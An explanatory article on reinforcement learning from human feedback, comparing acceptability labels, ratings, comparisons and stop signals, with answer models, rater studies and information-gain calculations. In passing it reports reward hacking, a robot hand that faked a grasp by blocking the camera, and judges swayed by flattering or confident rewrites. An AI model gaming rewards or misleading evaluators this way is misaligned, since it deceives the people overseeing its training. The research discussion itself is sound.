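# Teaching AI systems human values through acceptability labels and comparisons

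## What people are asked, and why the questions are simple

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People look at samples of that behaviour and answer short questions: is this acceptable, which of these two is better, how good is this on a scale of one to five? A program learns from their answers to predict how people would judge behaviour that nobody has looked at, and training then steers the system towards behaviour that the program scores highly. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and image generators, and AI companies use it to turn language models into chatbots.

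Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. Training changes the system's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions. A *behaviour* (*trajectory* in technical papers) is what the system does over a stretch of time, such as a robot's trip from a depot to a front door or a single reply from a language model. The reward for a behaviour is the sum of the rewards along the way, though many versions give later steps less weight.

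### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Elsewhere, a programmer has to write a reward function, which can be difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The function would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number for how well the cooking is going, and it is not clear how to write one. A rough substitute can lead to *reward hacking*, where the system scores highly through behaviour that people do not want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes cases of systems that pile up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and systems that leave a game early to escape negative rewards.

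Anyone can see whether a simulated one-legged robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers at the AI company spent two hours writing such a formula by hand. It multiplies a backward-roll term by a weighted mix of height, joint effort and backward slide, and it is not obviously a description of a backflip. The robot trained with it did flip, but the researchers judged its flip less elegant than that of a robot trained on about 900 human answers to the question of which of two clips looked more like a backflip. One person gave those answers in less than an hour. This is a single task, and the researchers who judged elegance also invented the method.

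*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) assumes that people's detailed preferences are too complex for simple rules, partly because they are intertwined with facts about the world. People often cannot state the rule behind an intuition, but they can judge a particular case. The essay therefore proposes asking many questions about particular cases and letting a learning algorithm find the pattern. It allows that the answers may be wrong, because people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thought than anyone can give them.

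People can sometimes demonstrate a task instead of judging attempts at it, but a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape is hard to steer, and flying a helicopter takes an expert. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Judging is also easier than demonstrating for language models, though the gap is smaller. Lambert writes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

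A person also cannot reward the system at every step, because training may take thousands of hours of experience and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Researchers instead use a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how highly people would judge a behaviour. A person answers questions about a small sample of the policy's behaviour, and the answers are used to train the reward model, which scores everything else. The policy then changes to earn higher scores, and the person answers questions about its new behaviour. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) report in *Learning through human feedback* that a person had to review around 0.1% of the system's behaviour.

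### Four kinds of question

An *acceptability label* sorts one behaviour into a class, which requires little of the person giving it. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train a program to play Tetris. After each piece landed, the trainer could press "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, press again for emphasis, or press nothing. The thumbs up and thumbs down beneath a chatbot's reply are the same two-class label. A third class is sometimes useful. For example, a person watching a robot might sort its actions into good, neutral and unsafe.

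The person who labels has to watch and judge the behaviour but need not be able to do the task. She also has to keep her standard steady, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as a heavy burden because a judgement of one behaviour in isolation has no built-in point of reference. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the system improves, so that they approve a Tetris move in the first game but not in the fifth.

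A *rating* is a score for one behaviour on a scale with several steps. In an example from *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the owner of a household robot rates its cleaning from 1 to 5 in an app. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. Every extra step adds a boundary that the person has to apply consistently, so a two-class label has one boundary and a ten-step scale has nine. According to *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on judging computer-generated video, raters disagree on borderline cases because they perceive quality as continuous, while the scale has separate steps.

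In a *comparison*, a person judges which of two behaviours is better. In the 2017 experiments, the person saw two short clips side by side above four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. For a language model, the pair might be two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course. Some interfaces also let the person indicate how much better one is, for example on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Although the person enters a single number, it compares the two replies and does not rate either one separately.

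A person comparing two behaviours doesn't need an absolute standard, because she judges each against the other. But she has to take in both, and they have to be comparable. Two robots that started in different rooms with different errands are hard to compare, and so are two behaviours that are nearly equal. *SoliReward* describes raters breaking ties arbitrarily, which adds noise to the data. With a tie button, raters still have to decide how close counts as a tie.

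Many researchers assume that comparing is easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues claimed this only for some domains, and later timings suggest it but are weak evidence. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate a caption and slightly less to make a comparison, even though comparing involved roughly twice as much reading. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric, but a rubric is a whole list of criteria to score, so the difference is little evidence about a plain rating.

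The effort a comparison takes depends far more on what people are comparing than on the format of the question. The clips of 2017 lasted one or two seconds, and people answered in three to five. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators still answered with one click, but they were choosing between two long chatbot replies to deliberately hard questions and needed 419 seconds on average, roughly a hundred times as long. The questions are simple in form, but the judgement they require can be as hard as the task itself.

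The remaining kind is hardly a question, since the person just watches a robot work and can stop it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the emergency stop as a choice between two behaviours, halting and carrying on. The person has to be present and attentive at the right moment, and she presses the button to prevent damage, so anything the robot learns is a by-product. Kaufmann and colleagues class stops as feedback that can supplement other kinds but isn't enough by itself for a system to learn a reward.

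When people can give feedback by stopping the system, it is also unclear what their silence means. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, silence may count as agreement if the person could have intervened and did not. Knox and Stone's Tetris program drew no conclusion from silence, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention or gone home. The same problem arises with chatbots when feedback comes from a *user*, who judges replies while using the product and only when she feels like it, rather than from an *annotator*, whom a company pays to judge the behaviours it selects. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down is probably delighted or annoyed, so her answer cannot be given the same weight as one that an annotator gave on request.

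### From Tetris to chatbots

Learning from reward and punishment signals came before learning from comparisons. The Tetris program used the TAMER framework, which Knox and Stone (2008) had introduced a year earlier. It learned to predict the trainer's signal and chose the move it predicted would earn the most approval. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, reaching that level about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a teacher. In 2011 two research groups independently proposed learning from comparisons, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined comparisons of video clips with large neural networks.

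Language models followed with OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise texts. The labellers liked sentences lifted whole from the original, so the model learned to copy. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback outperformed one nine times its size that had only imitated examples. Comparisons have since become the usual training data for chatbots, often with ratings kept alongside. Good human data is expensive. Lambert puts even a small contract at around half a million dollars, and many teams now have AI models give some or all of the answers. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI answers the latest models were trained on.

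### A delivery robot with four behaviours

An invented example shows exactly how labels and comparisons differ. Suppose a delivery robot can do four things. One person's *true reward* for each is a number measuring how much she actually wants it, which the robot cannot see. She calls a behaviour acceptable if its true reward is above her *threshold*, which is 0.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | True reward |
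|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps to the pavement and delivers on time | 2 |
| B | Keeps to the pavement and delivers late | 1 |
| C | Delivers on time by cutting across a flowerbed | −1 |
| D | Delivers on time by crossing a busy road against the light | −3 |

If she never makes a mistake, she labels A and B "acceptable" and C and D "unacceptable". These labels don't distinguish A from B, so a robot that learned from them alone would not learn to be punctual. It also would not learn that the road is worse than the flowerbed.

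Four behaviours make six pairs, and her comparisons of all six give the complete order A, B, C, D, but not the threshold for acceptability. Adding 4 to every reward gives 6, 5, 3 and 1, which makes all four behaviours acceptable without changing any comparison. Subtracting 3 from the original rewards gives −1, −2, −4 and −6, which makes none of them acceptable and again leaves the comparisons unchanged. The threshold matters when roadworks close the pavement and only C and D remain. A robot with perfect comparisons picks the flowerbed, but one with perfect labels has learned that both options are unacceptable and stays at the depot if its designers allowed that.

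Stopping the robot falls between a label and a comparison. If a halted robot is worth exactly 0 to her, she halts C and D and lets A and B run, which gives the robot the same information as her labels would. But if a halted robot blocks a wheelchair ramp and is worth −2, she lets C run even though she finds it unacceptable, because stopping it would be worse. A perfect rating could give both the order and the threshold if the scale had enough steps and one of them marked the edge of the acceptable, but she would have to use the scale consistently.

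Real people make mistakes, and real systems can affect what people see, so three properties of a question matter when a designer chooses what to ask. *Ease* is how little time, attention and expertise an answer requires. *Information* is how much the answer narrows down what the person wants. *Openness to manipulation* is how much the system can change her answer by influencing or misleading her instead of behaving better. For example, a simulated robot hand at OpenAI moved between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

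## How people answer: the standard model and how well it holds

People misclick, lose concentration and change their minds, so a program that learns from their answers has to allow for mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot's owner says that B, the late delivery, is better than A. She may not care about punctuality, or she may have pressed the wrong button. How much weight the program should give each explanation depends on its *answer model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person wants.

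*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single answer model for comparisons, labels, stops and several other kinds of feedback. It treats every answer as a choice among options. People tend to choose the option with the higher reward, but don't always do so.

### One formula for every kind of answer

The model starts from the options the person had. In a comparison, she sees both of them. When she watches a robot and does nothing, she is also choosing, because she could have pressed the stop button, but nobody listed her options. Jeon and colleagues call such a set of options implicit. The designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the program infer the wrong reward.

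Next, the model maps each option to a behaviour, because only behaviours have rewards. Jeon and colleagues write this mapping as ψ. In a comparison it is trivial, since choosing the left-hand clip stands for the behaviour in that clip. Pressing a robot's stop button stands for whatever the robot has done so far, followed by standing still. Not pressing it stands for the behaviour the robot was going to complete.

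The last part is a formula for how likely the person is to choose option c:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Here r(ψ(c)) is the true reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program gets probabilities by calculating the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how closely her answers follow her true reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows she picks the best option more reliably, and in the limit the program can be certain that the behaviour she chose has at least as much reward as any alternative.

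Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by imagining a person whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this one fact, the formula gives the most random, so using it adds no other assumptions about her. A person who falls further short has a lower β. Psychologists and economists also use the formula to model choices. It is a reasonable default, but only experiments can show whether people answer this way.

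### Comparisons, labels and stops

For a comparison of A with B, the formula gives

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β·r(A)) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The result is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for their 1952 paper. It is the standard formula for training a reward model on comparisons.

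In the delivery example with β = 1, the owner prefers A to B with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and A to D with probability σ(2 + 3) = 0.99. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so even perfect comparisons could not locate her threshold.

A label involves only one visible behaviour, so it is less obvious what the alternative is. Jeon and colleagues rely on evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. In their model, "reward" stands for the behaviour the person saw and "punish" for the behaviour she expected to see. If the reward of the expected behaviour serves as her threshold, the same algebra gives

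P("acceptable") = σ(β(r − threshold))

A label is then a comparison with a behaviour that exists only in the person's head. For the stop button, the formula gives

P(stop) = σ(β(r(halted) − r(continuing)))

The table applies both formulas to the delivery robot, with β = 1 and a threshold of 0. The last column is for a robot that would block the wheelchair ramp if it stopped.

| Behaviour | True reward | P("acceptable") | P(stop), halted robot worth 0 | P(stop), halted robot worth −2 |
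|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pavement, on time | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| B: pavement, late | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| C: flowerbed | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| D: busy road | −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Some of these numbers are implausible, since no real owner would stop one in eight punctual deliveries. Raising β to 3 fixes that, but it also means she prefers A to B 95% of the time, and she may be less sure than that. Using a single β treats every kind of answer as equally reliable, so Jeon and colleagues allow a different β for each answer when a program combines several kinds of feedback.

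To learn from an answer, the program runs the model backwards. Suppose it doesn't know whether the owner minds about the flowerbed and considers it equally likely that C's reward is −1 or +1. If the reward is −1, she calls C "unacceptable" with probability 0.73. If it is +1, she does so with probability 0.27. After one "unacceptable" label, the probability that the reward is −1 is therefore

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

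A second "unacceptable" label raises it to 0.88 if her mistakes are independent. But if she mislabelled C because she mistook the flowerbed for a weed patch, she will probably mislabel it again, and the second label adds almost no information.

β cannot be estimated separately from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Many reward models therefore omit β as a separate parameter and fold it into the rewards. This is harmless as long as β is the same for every person and every question.

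Some people pick the better option more reliably than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true size of each difference was known, which it never is with preferences. Taken together, the choices followed a logistic curve, as the standard model predicts. But its steepness, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. When one bar was a single step closer to the target, the first participant would pick it about 61% of the time and the second about 94%.

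### Labels move with expectations

The label model depends on where the person's threshold lies, so a program that treats the threshold as fixed will misinterpret her labels if it moves. Knox and Stone suspected such a shift in their Tetris trainers. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats).

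The researchers had programmed the dog's walks in advance. In the first two rounds, one group of trainers saw a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares. A second group saw an "alright" dog that took a long detour around the squares, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the three groups' feedback on the first step.

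Trainers who had been watching the bad dog gave that step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those with the alright dog and −10.8 from those with the good dog. Trainers mildly praised or clearly disapproved of the same step depending on what the dog had done before. Individual answers varied widely, and the researchers had told each trainer how good the dog was, which may have strengthened the effect. Still, the difference between the bad dog and each of the other two was unlikely to be due to chance.

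MacGlashan and colleagues explain the result with the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the system would do on average under its current policy. In the label model, this means the threshold is the system's own usual performance, so it rises as the system improves. This would also explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, because once the system always takes the good action, that action's advantage is zero. Trainers might also praise less because they are tired, so the dog experiment is better evidence than the tapering alone. However, the advantage doesn't match the trainers' numbers exactly. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is zero, but trainers gave it −18.3.

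If the delivery robot's owner adjusts her threshold in this way, her probability of accepting a late delivery varies widely over time. When she is used to a robot that tramples flowerbeds, her threshold is −1 and she accepts a late delivery with probability σ(1 + 1) = 0.88. When she is used to punctual deliveries on the pavement, her threshold is 2 and the probability falls to σ(1 − 2) = 0.27. A program that assumes a fixed threshold of 0 would estimate that lateness had become worse, although her true reward for it never changed.

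This kind of misreading can undo training. In their robot tests, MacGlashan and colleagues give an example in which TAMER, the framework behind the Tetris program, can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer's praise tapers off. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. But COACH also depends on an assumption about the trainer. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform poorly under each of three kinds of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

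Ratings have several thresholds, and people place them very differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people each rated 100 clips of a simulated robot, some of them for two robots. Each person chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and some put only a single clip in a class. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips in which the robot had earned similar scores in the simulator. A reward model that treats one person's "4" as equivalent to another's would learn partly from how each person uses the scale.

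### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

One reason to prefer comparisons is that they don't depend on a threshold, which can drift. But scores seem to contain all the information a comparison does, since two items' scores show which is higher. If people compared two items by silently scoring both, asking for the scores instead would lose no information.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to give a number for each item or to choose between pairs of items. They then converted the numbers into orderings and counted how often each method put two items in the wrong order.

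| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
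| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in every task, so they evidently do not compare by scoring first. The gap was largest for distances between cities, probably because many people know that one pair of cities is farther apart than another but have no idea of either distance in miles.

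The tagline and search-result tasks are most like the judgements used to train a chatbot, since they have no correct answer. For these two tasks, an "error" in the table means two people disagreed. Comparing reduced disagreement by only two percentage points for the taglines and five for the search results, so the experiments are much stronger evidence that comparing helps people judge facts than that it helps them express preferences.

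The times also need care because they are for a whole task. A pair covers two items with one answer, so part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers. More recent evidence on effort is mixed. The caption and rubric timings of 2026 slightly favoured comparisons, but Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by White and colleagues in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. The eight participants in Kharyal and colleagues' own study reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that rating is easy, but the study can't show whether it is easier than comparing because nobody in it made comparisons.

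Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer without giving better estimates, because a comparison has only two possible answers, while an accurate score between 0 and 100 can reveal much more. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the true values for three of the tasks by pooling the answers of five randomly chosen people at a time. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three. They also gave more accurate estimates of the values for distances (a squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for scores) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores.

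Shah and colleagues also proved that the error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as the number of answers grows, so the better format is the one whose answers are less noisy for the task. Consistent with this, *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) found that comparisons and ratings recovered artificial scores almost equally well for the same budget, with a slight edge for comparisons. Shah and colleagues advise designers to try both formats on a few items with known answers. Preferences have no known answers, so a designer can at best check whether people agree with one another and with themselves.

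### When ratings and comparisons disagree

If ratings and comparisons both measure the same true reward, they should usually agree about the same pair of behaviours. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with replies from a small language model. People rated individual replies from 1 to 7. Independently, people chose the better of two replies or called them equal. The researchers then checked, for 500 pairs with both kinds of answer, whether the higher-rated reply had also won the comparison.

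The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. In 14%, they produced opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of the ties come from the coarse rating scale, since people rated most replies 5, 6 or 7, and two replies with the same rating count as tied.

The remaining 41% agreement is low, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of wins and ties would agree about 33% of the time. But people also often disagree with each other when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side said "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is about 63%, so much of the contradiction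 between the formats may be ordinary disagreement between people.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons seems to come from the format. When the two gave different results, the replies tended to be close in quality, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people then decide on whichever aspect of quality they care about most. In one case, the people comparing replies chose a dense one because the alternative was dull, while the people rating marked the dense reply down for being dense and for ignoring part of the instructions.

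The format people used to judge replies also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rate and compare replies, then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, and people judged the picks against replies from a stronger model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly chosen replies 33.9%. When people judged by rating, this advantage disappeared, and the two reward models improved on a random reply by 4.3 and 5 percentage points. A company that both trains and evaluates with comparisons could therefore overestimate how much its system has improved.

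### Confident, wordy and flattering replies

A comparison may also draw people's attention to the wrong things. Seeing two replies side by side encourages the judge to look for differences, and the most visible difference may have nothing to do with quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using language models as the judges.

Researchers first produced pairs of replies that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, which a program could verify. One reply in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but the judges were to consider only the instructions. When the judges scored the replies separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two replies, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although a tie was always the right answer.

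In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of ordinary chatbot replies, recorded which one each judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing reply in one of the three styles. All three styles worked about equally well. Rewriting reversed the verdict in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% when the judge scored the replies separately. Comparisons are therefore easier to manipulate than separate scores, because a policy that learns to sound confident can win without giving a better answer.

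Separate scores may be harder to mislead partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives nearly every reply a 6 is hard to mislead but would also miss a small improvement. The rewriting may also have improved some of the ordinary replies, in which case a reversed verdict would be correct. Only the first experiment checked quality objectively.

These results are direct evidence about AI judges, though the four models tested were much weaker than current ones. They suggest only a hypothesis about people. The explanation, that a direct comparison exaggerates small differences in style, could apply to human readers too, but the human evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found that neither their human annotators nor GPT-3.5 favoured longer replies in comparisons. Their annotators also readily called two replies equal, doing so in 31% of comparisons.

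Similar overall agreement also doesn't show that models and people make the same mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 matched the human majority 60.5% of the time, almost as often as another person did, but the model and the person could have disagreed with the majority for entirely different reasons. Testing whether people are as easily distracted as the models would require giving people the same rewritten replies in both formats.

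### What people notice and what they would conclude

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split of votes can only mean that the two behaviours are about equally good. Xing points out that votes can also split evenly when one behaviour is much worse for a reason that takes effort to see, such as a false claim in a fluent reply or a plan that causes trouble a year later. People who don't make that effort are as likely to choose one behaviour as the other. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden".

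The argument borrows from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of gathering information. Where information is expensive, they gather less of it. Xing turns this into a modified answer model:

P(A over B) = σ(η + β · (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward the person would assign after considering everything relevant. Unlike in the standard model, β can differ from pair to pair. β is high when the important difference between the replies is easy to see and close to zero when that difference is hidden. The extra term η covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as which reply comes first or which looks more familiar. A confident tone could also be one of these influences.

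Differences in β between pairs can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three items, which could be three replies to a question about medicine. One is correct but very technical and has a reward of 2. One is readable but has a subtle mistake and a reward of 1. The last is readable, has a glaring mistake and is worth 0. The glaring mistake stands out when people compare the two readable replies, but comparing either of them with the technical one is hard work. With values that Xing considers, 100 comparisons of each pair would turn out roughly like this:

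| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical against subtle mistake | 60 to 40 |
| Technical against glaring mistake | 60 to 40 |
| Subtle mistake against glaring mistake | 88 to 12 |

The technical reply wins both of its contests and has 120 wins in total, but the reply with the subtle mistake has 40 + 88 = 128. Bradley–Terry ranks items by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts the reply with the subtle mistake first. A chatbot trained on that reward model would learn to write readable replies with subtle mistakes.

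Collecting more comparisons of the same kind or using a larger reward model does not solve this, because the votes determine only the sum η + β · (r(A) − r(B)), and many combinations of reward r, attention β and habit η give the same sum. Even when β is known and η is zero, halving β roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to find out which behaviour is better in hard comparisons.

Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different language models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds (the number inside σ) for X against Y plus the log odds for Y against Z must equal the log odds for X against Z. In the medical example they don't, since 0.4 + 2.0 is not 0.4. Using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log odds could not be explained by giving each model a single score. Chance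 alone would produce about 2.5%, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

The standard model is therefore slightly wrong for these votes, but it remains a good approximation. Inattention could explain the discrepancy, but so could combining voters with different tastes and questions on different subjects. The result also weakens when Xing counts ties as half a win for each side. We cannot tell from the votes how often people miss a hidden difference, because nobody knows what the voters would have concluded on reflection.

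Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In the experiment with the tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with almost as large a rise in its chance of being chosen as being one step closer to the target, although people may also look longer at a bar they have already decided to choose. It is unclear whether response times would be as useful for chatbot replies, because people spend most of the time reading, and someone who misses a hidden mistake may answer quickly and confidently.

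## How much each kind of answer tells, and what it leaves open

An answer model also lets a designer calculate how much a question is worth before anyone answers it. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward after one answer. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, as before the toss of a fair coin. In general, a program that gives each possibility a probability p has an uncertainty of

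H = −Σ p · log₂ p

This comes to 1 bit for a 50–50 split, 0.84 bits for a 73–27 split and 0 when the program is certain. Information gain is the uncertainty about the reward r before the answer, minus the average uncertainty after it:

I = H(r) − E[H(r | answer)]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. Swapping the roles of reward and answer gives the same number:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)]

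In this version, H(answer) is the program's uncertainty about the person's reply. E[H(answer | r)] is the average uncertainty that would remain given her true reward, r, because people make mistakes. With two possible answers, H(answer) is at most 1 bit, so a two-class label or a comparison without ties can provide at most 1 bit of information. Either one provides a full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person never makes mistakes.

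### Two doubts about the delivery robot

Suppose the program knows all the owner's rewards except the one for C, the flowerbed route, which is equally likely to be −1 or +1. With β = 1 and a threshold of 0, either label shifts the program's odds between these two values from 50–50 to 73–27, so labelling C yields 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits of information. The program could instead ask her to compare C with B, which is worth 1. If C is worth −1, she prefers B with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If C is worth +1, the two routes are worth the same and she picks at random. The comparison yields 0.13 bits.

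Now suppose the value of C is known, but A and B could be worth either 2 and 1 or 1 and 2, respectively. Comparing A with B gives 0.16 bits of information. Labelling A gives only 0.03 bits, because the owner is likely to call it acceptable either way, with probability 0.88 if it is worth 2 and 0.73 if it is worth 1.

| Question | Bits if the doubt is about C | Bits if the doubt is about A and B |
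|---|---|---|
| Label C | 0.16 | 0 |
| Compare C with B | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Label A | 0 | 0.03 |
| Compare A with B | 0 | 0.16 |

Whether to ask for a label or a comparison depends on what is unknown. A label is useful for determining whether a behaviour is acceptable, while a comparison is useful for ranking two behaviours that are both acceptable or both unacceptable.

The choice of partner also affects how much information a comparison yields. Comparing C with A yields 0.07 bits and comparing it with D yields 0.03, because the program can already guess both answers. The ideal partner would be worth exactly 0, halfway between the two possibilities for C. That comparison would yield 0.16 bits, the same as the label, because labeling C in effect compares it with the threshold.

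Comparing behaviours A and B requires watching both, as does labelling each one separately. The two labels together yield 0.05 bits, a third of what the comparison yields. They are useful only when she accepts one behaviour and rejects the other, which happens about 32% of the time. In that case they give the same evidence as a comparison.

All these numbers are small because β = 1 describes an error-prone person. Three "unacceptable" labels in a row would leave the program only 95% sure that C is worth −1. With β = 3, a single label of C would yield 0.72 bits.

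The more possible answers a question has, the more information an answer can carry. A rating on a ten-step scale can carry up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and Kharyal and colleagues argue for ratings partly because a two-way comparison can carry only one. A ranking of five behaviours has 120 possible orders, so it can carry up to 6.9 bits. People often give less information than these maximums allow, for example when someone rating on the ten-step scale cannot tell a 6 from a 7.

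Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested rankings on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with an AI model ranking three, four or five images at a time. In each task, at least one ranking size matched or beat pairwise comparisons. They did not assume that a longer ranking was always better, since it is more likely to include images that are hard to tell apart. Fatigue is a main reason for not asking people for long rankings, and the AI model doesn't tire.

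### What no number of comparisons settles

Some uncertainty about the reward function remains however many answers people give, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same answers. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*, which is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much uncertainty remains for several kinds of feedback by identifying which reward functions would produce the same answers.

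Comparisons of whole behaviours leave an added constant open, as the delivery robot showed. Skalse and colleagues prove that they also leave open when the robot earns its reward. A reward model might give the robot 5 points for reaching the garden gate and take them back at the front door. The total is the same for every completed delivery, so no comparison of whole deliveries can reveal the mistake. In general, one can choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number and change the reward for a step from situation s to situation s′ into

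new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the factor that gives later steps less weight. Added up over a behaviour, the new terms cancel except for −Φ at the start. If Φ has the same value k in every starting situation, the total for every behaviour falls by k and all comparisons stay the same. The best policy stays the same too, so this ambiguity does little harm unless someone reads the scores for single steps as judgements of those steps.

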